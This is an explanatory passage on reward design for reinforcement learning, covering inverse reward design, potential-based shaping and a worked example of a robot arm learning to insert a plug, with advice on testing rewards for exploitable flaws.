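Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, starts from the assumption that the designer has probably left something out. The agent treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and asks which true rewards would have led a sensible designer to write it for the training environment. In terms of probability,

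P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward, training environment) × P(true reward)

Suppose a designer trains a robot arm with a reward that doesn't mention cables, and the arm later encounters one. It initially assigns a 50% probability that the designer minds if it drags cables. If the training environment had no cables, the designer would have written the same reward either way, so the probability stays at 50%. If there were cables everywhere, the missing penalty is evidence that the designer doesn't mind. Suppose a designer who minded would have forgotten the penalty 20% of the time, and one who didn't mind would have left it out 90% of the time. The probability that the designer minds then falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%.

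Suppose a shortcut across the cable saves 1 unit of time but does 4 units of harm if the designer minds. The arm should avoid the shortcut in the first case, where the expected harm is 2, and take it in the second, where the expected harm is 0.73. An agent that took the written reward literally would take the shortcut in both cases.

Booth and colleagues say their study supports this approach, because experts treated rewards as rough guides to what they wanted. But the usual version of the method assumes that the written reward leads to good behaviour at least in the training environment, and many of the experts' rewards in the study failed even there. The method also needs a list of possible true rewards, and it can't protect anything the list leaves out.

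### Working through one task

These projects and experiments suggest an order in which to make the decisions. Some of the steps have evidence behind them, while others are only advice:

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Write the task metric first | Advice from Knox and colleagues |
| Measure how often the starting policy succeeds | Evidence that training can fail completely when it never does |
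| Try help outside the reward | Evidence from robots and games |
| Add hints one at a time, as potentials | Proof that potentials preserve the best policy; adding them singly is advice |
| Compare imagined runs | Evidence that this finds errors in published driving rewards |
| Retrain for longer and with another algorithm | Evidence that rewards can fail when either changes; the remedy is advice |
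| Judge by the task metric in new runs | Evidence that scores from a search can be too high |

Suppose a robot arm has 20 seconds to insert a plug into a socket 30 cm away. The designer measures how often the plug goes in and how often the socket breaks. The task reward gives 1 for inserting the plug and a penalty for breaking the socket. Either event ends the attempt.

The designer then runs the untrained arm 1,000 times in simulation, and it succeeds three times. At a success rate of 10%, trying the task reward alone would make sense, but at 0.3% the arm would learn very slowly. If it had never succeeded, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, so a short test can't tell a hard task from an impossible one.

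Help outside the reward comes next. The arm can start with the plug partly in the socket and move back as it improves, since pulling a plug out is easy. Say that it learns to succeed from up to 5 cm away but no farther. The designer now adds a hint, using the potential

Φ = 1 − d/30

where d is the distance to the socket in centimetres, and Φ is zero when the attempt ends. With γ = 0.99, moving from 10 cm to 9 cm earns about 0.026 and moving back costs 0.04. Close to the socket, however, a move has to cover more than 3 mm to earn anything, and inserting a plug takes finer movements than that. Raising γ to 0.999 reduces this to 0.3 mm.

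If the arm still fails because it holds the plug at the wrong angle, the designer can add a second potential for the angle. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each new shaping term gives the agent something else to exploit. Adding terms one at a time makes it easier to tell which one caused a problem.

Before training on any new reward, the designer can score a few imagined runs by hand. Suppose a colleague proposes rewarding the arm with Φ at every step, instead of rewarding changes in Φ. At ten steps per second, an arm that hovers just outside the socket for 20 seconds scores nearly 200, while one that inserts the plug after five seconds scores at most 51, so the proposed reward favors hovering. When changes in Φ are rewarded instead, hovering scores a total of zero and inserting the plug scores 0.95.

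Knox recommends comparing risks in the same way. If the reward is 1 for success and −1 for breaking the socket, an arm that breaks one socket in ten and otherwise succeeds averages 0.8, compared with 0 for not trying. If the factory would rather leave the plug out than break more than one socket in 1,000, the penalty has to be 999. A penalty that large would teach an untrained arm not to try, so the designer should increase it gradually. Designers may not think of every situation worth checking, but Booth and colleagues mention a method by He and Dragan that searches for environments where a reward encourages the wrong behaviour.

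The designer then trains the arm again, perhaps for three times as long, and once more with a different algorithm. If the shaped return keeps rising while the arm inserts fewer plugs or breaks more sockets, the problem is probably the reward. If both returns stay low with one algorithm, that algorithm probably can't learn from this reward.

The last test uses new runs, including some on the real arm, and counts only plugs and sockets. If the arm breaks nothing in 300 attempts, the designer can be fairly confident that it breaks fewer than one socket per 100 attempts. For the same confidence that it breaks fewer than one per 1,000, the designer needs about 3,000 attempts without a breakage, which would take about 17 hours at 20 seconds each.
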